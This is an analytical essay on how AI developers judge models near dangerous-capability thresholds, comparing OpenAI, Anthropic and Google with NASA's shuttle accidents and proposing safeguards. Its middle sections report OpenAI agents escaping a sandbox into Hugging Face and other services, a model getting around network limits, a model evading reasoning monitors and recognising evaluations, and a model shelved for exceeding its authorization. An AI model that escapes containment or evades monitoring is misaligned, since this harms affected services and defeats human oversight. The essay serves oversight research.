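OpenAI ran the decisive tests over a few days, reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and testing. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

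OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. Its rule required a halt only until it had specified Critical safeguards, and it could argue that it was now specifying them. But it was writing the standard while applying it, so outsiders had no earlier text they could use to judge whether the controls were strong enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, although it had originally expected to finish an update before this situation arose.

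### The evidence that Astra was Critical

*Path to Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's evidence for the final designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because descriptions of known flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In this test, Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

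Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control.

These results are much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, and finding such flaws in real software is close to what the Critical threshold describes. The match is still incomplete because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI described successes against browser software and one operating system. It did not say how many other systems Astra had tried.

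OpenAI inferred from a few systems that Astra could do the same to many. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had faced a similar gap between its tests and its definition of the threshold, and concluded that the model was below the threshold. Neither developer had a score that showed whether its model had reached the threshold, but OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

OpenAI released Astra despite the declaration, having judged in the same post that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days after the post. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees safety work, told reporters that the extra protections might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety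 guardrails*.

Once a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold, people have to judge its safeguards instead of its capability verdict. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who tried 20 times would still have an 83% chance of getting past the model at least once, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including automated classifiers and action against suspicious accounts, so a single success would not necessarily produce a usable attack.

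OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative by giving it very hard tasks and planting decoy targets it could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Mowshowitz describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without showing it. A model that recognises a decoy may behave better in the test than elsewhere.

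### Self-improvement and the research intern

In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High capability in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was the first model it deployed externally with a High rating for self-improvement, so GPT-6 Astra, released that September, did not have that rating.

Three days after the date on GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI made a claim that sounds close to High capability. In *Research acceleration*, it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

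OpenAI's two statements could both be true. A strong mid-career engineer is more capable than an intern, and can take a loosely defined problem, choose an approach and notice when a result makes no sense. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took between four and eight hours. The High criterion also concerns the effect on every researcher's work compared with 2024, whereas the intern claim describes the kind of task a system can complete.

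A system that can take over several days of a researcher's work should at least be near the High threshold. OpenAI confirmed this about ten weeks later by placing GPT-6.2 Astra at High, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High instead of dodging the issue.

This declaration required fairly little new work from OpenAI. The only specific requirement for High in self-improvement is a level of security that OpenAI already needed because of its biology and cyber verdicts. OpenAI still increased monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 Astra, though Mowshowitz doubted that they would be enough when they mattered most. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, which is one of the main ways OpenAI looks for harmful plans.

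Critical would be much harder to declare, since it could require a halt. One way to meet it is to make progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI could confirm this only afterwards, as Anthropic could with its doubled pace. The other way, a superhuman research scientist, could in principle give earlier warning. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That statement concerns something close to Critical, so a model could still be at High.

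### Two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and some smaller experiments on hold for longer.

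OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the changes caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that used tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

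These measures did not prevent another incident. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a research model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, with the training systems now cut off from the live internet.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before training restarted. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it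 covers only the routes the agents tried.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found a weakness in the monitoring during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

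In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, it had resumed both training and releases.

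The day after that release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic, whose models had been involved in similar incidents, halted its external cyber evaluations that summer and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

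### Test results or real incidents?

OpenAI's earlier threshold assessments had not led it to stop training. When it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, it added safeguards and released both models. The framework requires safeguards at High but does not require a pause, so OpenAI did not breach it by continuing.

The August 2026 result for Astra led OpenAI to pause activities that lacked the new controls, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August. But OpenAI had restricted its research systems before it reached its conclusion about Astra, because of the Hugging Face incident.

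OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: a model's escape onto the internet and the evidence about Astra. But its September account describes that month's two-week training pause as a response to the escape, as does Business Standard, and the pause covered more than Astra. The escape therefore better explains the general pause, while the threshold result better explains the extra restrictions on Astra. It is impossible to know how much OpenAI would have paused in response to the test result alone.

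The July incident also happened below Critical, the level at which the framework calls for a halt. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face did not have that designation. Yet OpenAI had already warned in the framework in 2025 that a model with High cyber capability might escape a sandbox, and had required protection against misaligned actions when such models were in large-scale internal use.

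OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, and did not monitor every other run that used tools. It later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the test in which the models escaped, and a more accurate capability score would not have corrected that.

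OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI stopping a model's public release because of what it found beforehand. The problem was how reliably the model stayed within its instructions, not how close it came to a capability threshold. OpenAI had tightened its requirements for such behaviour after July, so the earlier incident may also have affected how seriously it took the finding.

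## Where the AI cases resemble the shuttle cases and where they differ

In both shuttle series and all four AI series, an organisation repeatedly got a result that it had once meant to treat as a warning, and continued. The weapons row in the table covers only Anthropic's higher threshold because, starting with Claude Opus 4, the company stopped trying to rule out the lower one.

| Series | Standard | Recurring result | Reason for accepting it | Who could stop | What ended the series |
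|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster seals | No erosion | Eroded O-rings | Calculated limits, then the experience base | NASA managers | Loss of Challenger |
| Tank foam | No debris from the tank | Foam hits on the orbiter | A familiar repair job | NASA managers | Loss of Columbia |
| Google, cyber | Critical capability level | Alert threshold reached by four models | Failed hard tests, later too little help to attackers | Google's internal review bodies | Argon, when Google could not rule out that it was approaching the level |
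| Anthropic, weapons | CBRN-4, later CB-2 | "Not crossed", with falling confidence | Critical errors, later no substitute for top specialists | Anthropic's leaders | Nothing by early October 2026 |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI R&D-4, later a doubled pace | High test scores, "not crossed" | Staff judgement and observed weaknesses | Anthropic's leaders | Nothing by early October 2026 |
| OpenAI, cyber | High, later Critical | Below the next threshold | Internal assessment, later safeguards as well | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee | OpenAI's own finding that Astra was Critical |

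In every row, the people who could stop a launch or release also had a schedule to keep. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticise the report on the model's capabilities before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. An internal critic is better than none, but NASA also had internal safety staff, and they did not prevent the shuttle accidents.

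The biggest difference, shown in the last column, is that accidents ended both shuttle series, while OpenAI and Google changed their verdicts without a catastrophe. But some of the AI series, unlike the shuttle series, are not yet complete. The row for the booster seals would also have had no accident in it in the summer of 1985.

### Four mechanisms

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers may be drifting towards failure as NASA did, however capable their models become. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters. Two, production pressure and structural secrecy, also appear in Vaughan's account of NASA. The others are false assurance from prior success, where people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, and the erosion of independent oversight as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate.

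Besides Challenger, discussions of normalization of deviance cover the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In some ways, Boeing is a closer match for the AI developers than NASA is. Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe and added software called MCAS to correct the handling. During development, it gave this software more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, was supposed to oversee. AI developers likewise set their own thresholds, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

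Of the four mechanisms, weak oversight fits the AI series best. The developer made the decision in all four AI cases, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its case on automated research. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, though, because no American regulator has yet had powers over AI releases comparable to the legal powers the FAA neglected.

The evidence for production pressure is weaker than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they write that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Three of the four works they cite to support this were published between 2014 and 2018, before any AI developer had a threshold policy, so those works can't show how developers apply one. Anthropic's admission that it tested Opus 4.6 under time pressure is better evidence. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic now releases models every month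 or two and gives outside testers only days.

The system cards contain little false assurance from prior success. NASA's managers openly cited the survival of earlier flights as evidence of safety, whereas the developers rely on tests the models failed, expert opinion and comparisons with other models. The clearest example of reasoning from prior success came from an outsider, METR, which accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because months of public use had passed without worrying reports. Developers do reuse earlier verdicts, as Anthropic did when it judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with Mythos 5.

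Structural secrecy is very difficult to check from outside because it concerns what decision-makers knew. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who said, when they left AI companies, that products had come first. The researchers' statements show that some warnings did not change decisions, but they don't show whether leaders heard the warnings and disagreed or never heard them.

The paper also claims that mechanisms found one at a time in the historical cases appear together in AI. But its own account of Challenger includes at least two of them, and Vaughan thought no single cause would have been enough to produce the drift at NASA.

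Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' departures, revised policies and gaps in testing are consistent with normalization, but also with organisations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They think the full evidence of drift exists only after a disaster.

### An O-ring comparison with errors in it

A 2026 forum essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, makes a narrower comparison between O-ring erosion and a weakness Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic said there that staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it. The writer argues that NASA and Anthropic each documented a danger and then came to accept it as normal.

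Several of the supporting claims are wrong or unproven. The writer quotes Anthropic as calling this "a risk we are actively monitoring" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, which says Anthropic is developing mitigations. The writer also claims that ASL-4 was still undefined in April 2026, but by then Anthropic had defined two thresholds at that level, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and had judged Opus 4.6 against both. A complaint about safeguards would have been fairer, because Anthropic had not fully worked them out for its highest research threshold.

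The writer cites no source for the claim that nobody independently checked the affected software. The comparison with Thiokol's overruled engineers is also weak, because Anthropic's account of the release decision describes doubts about the evidence but no researcher arguing against release.

The disclosed weakness is still a concern. Engineers could see and measure an eroded ring, but a model that corrupted its own tests might just produce a wrong score that looked like any other. One disclosure about one model is not a drift, but the practice would start to look like one if Anthropic continued it and no longer thought it worth mentioning. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another forum critique, raises the same problem but adds that Anthropic's transparency made the criticism possible.

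### Can a model below the threshold be deviant?

The shuttle's specifications allowed no O-ring erosion, so every eroded ring violated them. A model that scores just below a capability threshold is within the rule, so one could say there is no deviance to normalize.

NASA's engineers could have given a similar answer, since they had signed waivers and followed the agency's procedures. More importantly, some AI policies required more than a score below a threshold. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, quote the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which called for "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Opus 4.6 came out, allowed the company to release a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards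 were in place.

Anthropic's two verdicts on Opus 4.6 fare differently by that standard. On automated research, Anthropic was unsure how close the model was to AI R&D-4, but it already had the required security and prepared the required report on sabotage risks. On biology, it had no higher set of safeguards in place. One trial gave some reassurance, since experts got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5 and made slightly more critical errors. But Anthropic reported "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about the verdict, partly because it had limited access to information on who might build biological weapons and what help they would need.

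It is hard to call a threshold far away when the developer is substantially unsure whether the model has crossed it. Still, this was not a clear breach. Anthropic never said how far was far enough, and an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied the distance test to models with ASL-2 safeguards. For a model moving up to ASL-3, that edition required a further assessment "to confirm that further safeguards are not necessary". Anthropic's biology verdict on Opus 4.6 fell somewhat short of confirmation in the ordinary sense, so the verdict is a better parallel to erosion than a low score would be.

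Google's case is different because reaching its alert threshold for cyberattacks only obliged it to look more closely. Four Gemini models reached that threshold, and Google broke no rule by continuing. The danger is that the alert becomes what Vaughan called a routine signal. If every new model sets it off, staff can't use it to identify which model needs more attention.

A developer may also have no threshold to stay below. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks when Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so the company broke no rule by releasing the model. It said it could no longer use its existing cyber tests to track progress. Barkett and colleagues warn that when a technology is young, industry practice becomes the standard.

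### Improving models have to pass through the zone

Even a careful developer will get near-threshold results if its models improve gradually. Suppose any score within 10 points of a threshold counts as near, and each model scores 2 points higher than the last. About five models in a row will be near the threshold, and the verdict "not crossed" can be correct every time. If the developer releases models twice as often, with half the improvement each time, about ten will be near it. The number of near-threshold verdicts therefore depends heavily on the release schedule and is poor evidence of normalization by itself.

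The reasons behind the verdicts are much better evidence. A developer whose models are simply improving can keep the same test and pass mark until a model exceeds it. OpenAI's cyber verdicts rose with its models, from below High to High and then Critical. Google kept its cyber verdict at "not reached" while its reasons changed, and Anthropic introduced new wording for CB-2 twelve days before it published its verdict on Mythos 5.

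Sometimes a test becomes too easy for a developer's models, and the developer has to change its reasons for judging them below the threshold. It matters whether the developer decided, before seeing the result, what would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic decided this in advance for its staff survey on Opus 4.5 but not for the one on Opus 4.6, and Google published no pass mark for its harder cyber challenges.

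Models may also pass through the range just below a threshold too quickly for anyone to respond. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that warning tests work only if some measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. The two abilities could appear together, or the gap between them could be shorter than the time between tests. There might then be no run of near-threshold results, so the absence of one would not be reassuring.

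### A quiet release is a weak test

The shuttle kept much the same design from flight to flight, so one safe flight provided some information about the next. Each new AI model is a different and usually more capable system. This weakens the comparison, but it also makes a history of harmless releases even less reassuring than NASA's flight record. The way a company judges its models can still become normal, because much of its staff, methods and assumptions may carry over from one model to the next.

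Every launch put the shuttle's booster seals under pressure, but a model's ability to help with weapons leads to an attack only if someone wants to use it, gets access and then succeeds in the physical work. Suppose a capable group has a 5% chance of seriously attempting an attack with a given dangerous model before its successor arrives, and the attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding and becoming known. That model would then have only a 1% chance of causing a visible disaster.

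Suppose an observer initially thinks six successive models are equally likely to be all dangerous or all harmless. After six releases without a disaster, the observer should lower the estimated chance that they are dangerous only slightly, from 50% to 48.5%.

Developers get much less feedback from real events on their verdicts about biological weapons than on those about cyberattacks or automated research. Victims of cyberattacks often notice them, and a company whose models had automated its research would probably notice a change in pace. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had declared any model Critical, so OpenAI had a real incident to learn from as well as test scores.

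The test scores are also harder to interpret than O-ring damage. Engineers could measure how much rubber a ring had lost, but a score shows only what a model did under the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave the model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

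With errors that large, a margin of 2% or 10% below a threshold means little. Developers try to prevent such errors. Anthropic, for example, tested versions of Opus 4.6 without safety training and counted the highest score any version achieved. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators with such advantages could assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding a model's abilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, which makes a finding that a model is just under CB-2 less reliable than the same finding for CB-1.

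### The drifts that nobody investigated

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how normalization works, but not how often it ends in failure. If 5 drifts in 100 led to disaster, a researcher who started from the disasters would find a drift behind each one and miss the other 95. In a less alarming example from the shuttle program, NASA relaxed its rule on cracked turbine blades in the main engines, and the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

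A resemblance to NASA is therefore no basis for estimating the chance of an AI disaster, but it can help people decide what to examine, such as whether a company has changed its reasons or reused an earlier verdict. Even a rare failure may be unacceptable if it could kill thousands of people, but that argument depends on the possible harm, and the shuttle history adds little to it.

AI developers also know much more about normalization than NASA did before Challenger, as Anthropic's "frog-boiling" warning suggests. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically". NASA's history offers some support for their claim, since NASA lost Columbia seven years after Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger.

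The developers' actions are better evidence than their knowledge. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical, although the evidence in each case also allowed a less serious conclusion. A company used to explaining away worrying results could easily have done so again. Caution was easier because both companies had safeguards ready, and Anthropic has not taken a similar step for CB-2. Still, these decisions are evidence against the idea that developers inevitably come to accept worrying results as normal.

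### Six narrow verdicts in a row

A narrow verdict can be reasonable by itself. But suppose a developer judges six successive models to be below a threshold, and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47.

If a single flaw would make all six verdicts wrong, the chance is only 10%. The table also includes an intermediate case, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw and enough separate error to bring each verdict's total chance of being wrong to 10%.

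| Source of error | Chance of at least one wrong verdict | Average number wrong, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each model | 47% | 1.3 |
| Partly shared | 31% | 1.9 |
| Wholly shared | 10% | 6 |

The expected number of wrong verdicts is 0.6 in every row. When models share a source of error, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is lower, but an error affects more models when it occurs.

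When a developer reuses the same tests, its errors are likely to be similar from one model to the next. If the tests fail to bring out an ability in the first model, they may fail to do so in the sixth for the same reason. If one model has crossed the threshold unnoticed, more capable successors have probably crossed it too. Six results below the threshold may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

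Changing the tests makes the errors more independent. This makes it more likely that at least one verdict is wrong, but also more likely that a later test will reveal an earlier mistake. Google's new cyber challenges had this advantage, whereas Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 did not.

The 10% is an illustration, and the real chance would probably rise as models got closer to the threshold. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025. None of the frameworks provided for estimating such probabilities or adequately accounted for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

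### How late a crossing might come to light

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of how long a crossing can go undetected. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, set the threshold at 5 and assume that AI systems move up one level per time step. A developer's estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test detects it. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance that they still have not revealed a crossing when the system is d levels past the threshold is

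e^(−kd).

With a sensitivity of 2, the developer detects the crossing after half a step on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the developer takes 1.5 steps when it detects the crossing at all, and has just under a 10% chance of missing it completely. If each release added one level, a developer with the less sensitive tests would often release one or two models before noticing.

The results are much worse if few tests cover abilities beyond the threshold. When Bova and colleagues reduced the sensitivity to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, the weaker set of tests had a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether. When they put the threshold beyond that drop in sensitivity, the chance rose above 80%. Something similar had happened in automated research by 2026. METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably, and Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its automated tests.

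Their model also supports treating repeated verdicts as based partly on the same evidence. If a developer reruns the same tests on a slightly better system, it already knows the results of the easier ones. Only tests whose difficulty falls between the old and new levels of ability provide new information.

Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as another obstacle. People may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, especially near a deadline, and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. This is fairly close to normalization, but they don't simulate it. They chose the numbers in their model for illustration, left out false alarms, and say that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model helps show which gaps in testing matter most, but it can't show how late any actual developer would be.

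### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues propose partly distinguishing normalization from learning by comparing successive versions of developers' policies with the events that came before each change. Changes that follow new safety information would point to learning, while changes that follow competitive events would point to normalization. Barkett and colleagues also expect policies to become more permissive and exceptions for competition to become entrenched if normalization is at work, and thresholds to be qualified or strengthened if developers are learning.

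The proposed test gives different results for two changes Anthropic made about three months apart. One was its November 2025 promise to write sabotage risk reports for more capable models. This counts as learning under the test because it followed new safety information (Opus 4.5's high scores on the automated research tests) and added a duty. Anthropic kept the promise by publishing a report on Opus 4.6 shortly after the model's launch.

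But the promise also made the threshold less important. Since Anthropic was writing the report anyway, it had less need to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Three months later, Anthropic applied similar reasoning much more widely.

The second change, the policy rewrite of February 2026, was mixed. Anthropic made it partly because its tests could no longer settle whether its models were dangerous. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced regular Risk Reports and set out procedures for outside review, which looks like learning. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, saying that competitors would carry on. The new policy included an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, effective in July.

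The pause pledge had already weakened before 2026. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic originally promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but removed that promise from a later version. It then dropped the pledge to pause as well. Its models were getting closer to the thresholds during this time, so it is hard to see how new safety information could have made preparation less useful. By the proposed test, removing the promise to prepare looks like normalization.

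Comparing each new provision with the company's stated reason for it is more informative about why a policy changed than dates alone, because safety findings and competing releases are both frequent. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published its doubts about Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, so almost any policy change that month would have followed both kinds of event.

The proposed test also leaves out a third possibility, that a company loosens its policy deliberately. Anthropic announced a change to its policy and gave competition as a reason. Whether or not that was the right choice, it is closer to a calculated trade-off than to the gradual drift Vaughan described. Normalization would be a better description if later versions of the policy kept the weaker commitment and the people applying it no longer thought it needed a justification.

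## Rules for keeping near-threshold results from becoming routine

A developer is less likely to drift this way if it agrees on rules before the next near-threshold result. Five rules could each interrupt a different step in the process Vaughan described. The case for them rests mainly on the shuttle history, because AI developers have not followed them long enough to show whether they work.

Most of the rules already appear, usually in a weaker form, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

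### Fresh evidence for every model

After a safe landing, NASA treated its earlier judgment about damage as a precedent for accepting more of it. A developer can avoid this mistake by refusing to count an earlier release without known harm as evidence that a new model is safe. Barkett and colleagues propose this, and say that each more capable generation of models needs its own evidence of safety. They want developers to treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof", but that wording is unfortunate because NASA went wrong by relying on precedents.

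The rule can still allow some comparisons between models. If good tests put one model well below a threshold and a second model is no more capable, the first model's result is evidence that the second is also below the threshold.

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but a developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant tests, apart from negligible error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This comes close to letting a developer justify a release by pointing to an earlier one. The Code does not expressly stop a developer from using a model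 cleared by comparison as the reference for the next one, so minor increases could add up.

The main drawback is the time testing takes. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer that released a model every month and tested one at a time would need 240 business days a year, which is almost all of them. It could hire more testers, but trials with human participants would still be slow.

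### A record of every margin and reason

A developer could give the people approving a release a single page showing every earlier model's margin, the test behind it and the reason for the verdict. This would keep them from judging each result in isolation, which is how NASA judged foam strikes.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers study successive policies and model cards in a similar way, but they don't propose requiring developers to do so. Under the Code, developers must log how and why they change their safety frameworks and their reports on each model. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, which would help a later reader check those reasons. But the Code doesn't require developers to compare their reasons across models. The EU's AI Office receives the full reports, while the public may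 see only summaries.

The page would take little work to write. Keeping the results comparable would take more, because a developer that adopts a new test would have to run the old one alongside it for at least one model. A detailed record of weapons tests could also help an attacker, so developers would have to share some of it only with regulators.

### An action fixed before the alert

An alert can become routine if people decide what it means only after it arrives. Marshall's booster manager had that freedom when he waived the same launch constraint for six flights. A developer could instead commit in advance to a specific response, such as applying the next level of safeguards or having an outside group repeat the test.

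Google waits until an alert to decide what its response plan will contain. The Code goes somewhat further by requiring developers to describe in advance the safeguards they would need at each tier of risk. If they can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, they must also act before proceeding, for example by restricting the release.

The Code also calls for a safety margin, which must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must consider how accurate similar past assessments were, too. These are the right factors, but the Code sets no minimum margin. A model that scores 2 points below a threshold, with a measurement error of 9 points, should fail any margin that accounts for the error.

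*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a more definite margin. Its hypothetical developer leaves room for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements have used up that room, the developer has to argue again that the model is safe.

A developer could also treat test results the way OpenAI treats serious monitoring alerts, pausing by default unless staff can show that the alert was false. The developer would need more time to check test results than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for alerts.

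### A burden of proof on those who want to release

A developer can treat a model as over the threshold whenever the evidence is unclear, so that the burden of proof does not reverse as it did before both shuttle accidents.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues say reviewers should start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer also has to explain why a model below the threshold would be safe enough, rather than only state that it followed its own policy. The Code similarly requires a detailed justification and lets developers proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

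Such proof can take much more testing. To lower the upper bound on Gemini 3 Pro's success rate at full cyberattacks from 21% to 5%, Google would have needed 59 challenges without a success, instead of 13. For biological weapons, Anthropic has said it cannot make a strong case that the risk is low, so under this rule it would have to apply the higher safeguards or hold back the model.

Safety cases became common in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on whether complying with design rules was enough. Critics say they can give false assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

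### Authority to stop outside the chain that ships

People responsible for a schedule may sincerely come to see a problem as minor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA give control of all waivers to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to have a safety group that can halt a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. They also want safety objections to receive written answers, which the Marshall engineers did not get when they warned about the booster joint.

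A company can meet the Code's requirement on responsibilities partly by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. But the same arrangement makes executives who do run those areas responsible for managing the risk, and it does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release.

The Code also calls for evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on the developer. A developer that searches properly and finds no qualified ones may proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty. The developer must also give independent evaluators access to released models, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This limit is an improvement on the veto Anthropic held over METR's review of Opus 4.6.

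An independent authority also has drawbacks. It needs access to confidential work, and it may be too cautious if people blame it for disasters but not for delaying useful models.

### What laws and promises had added by December 2026

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that it requires annual independent audits, unlike the California and New York laws that legislators largely modelled it on. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't become compulsory until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

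Several requirements in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* are relevant to near-threshold results. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The internal-use requirement matters for automated research. The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

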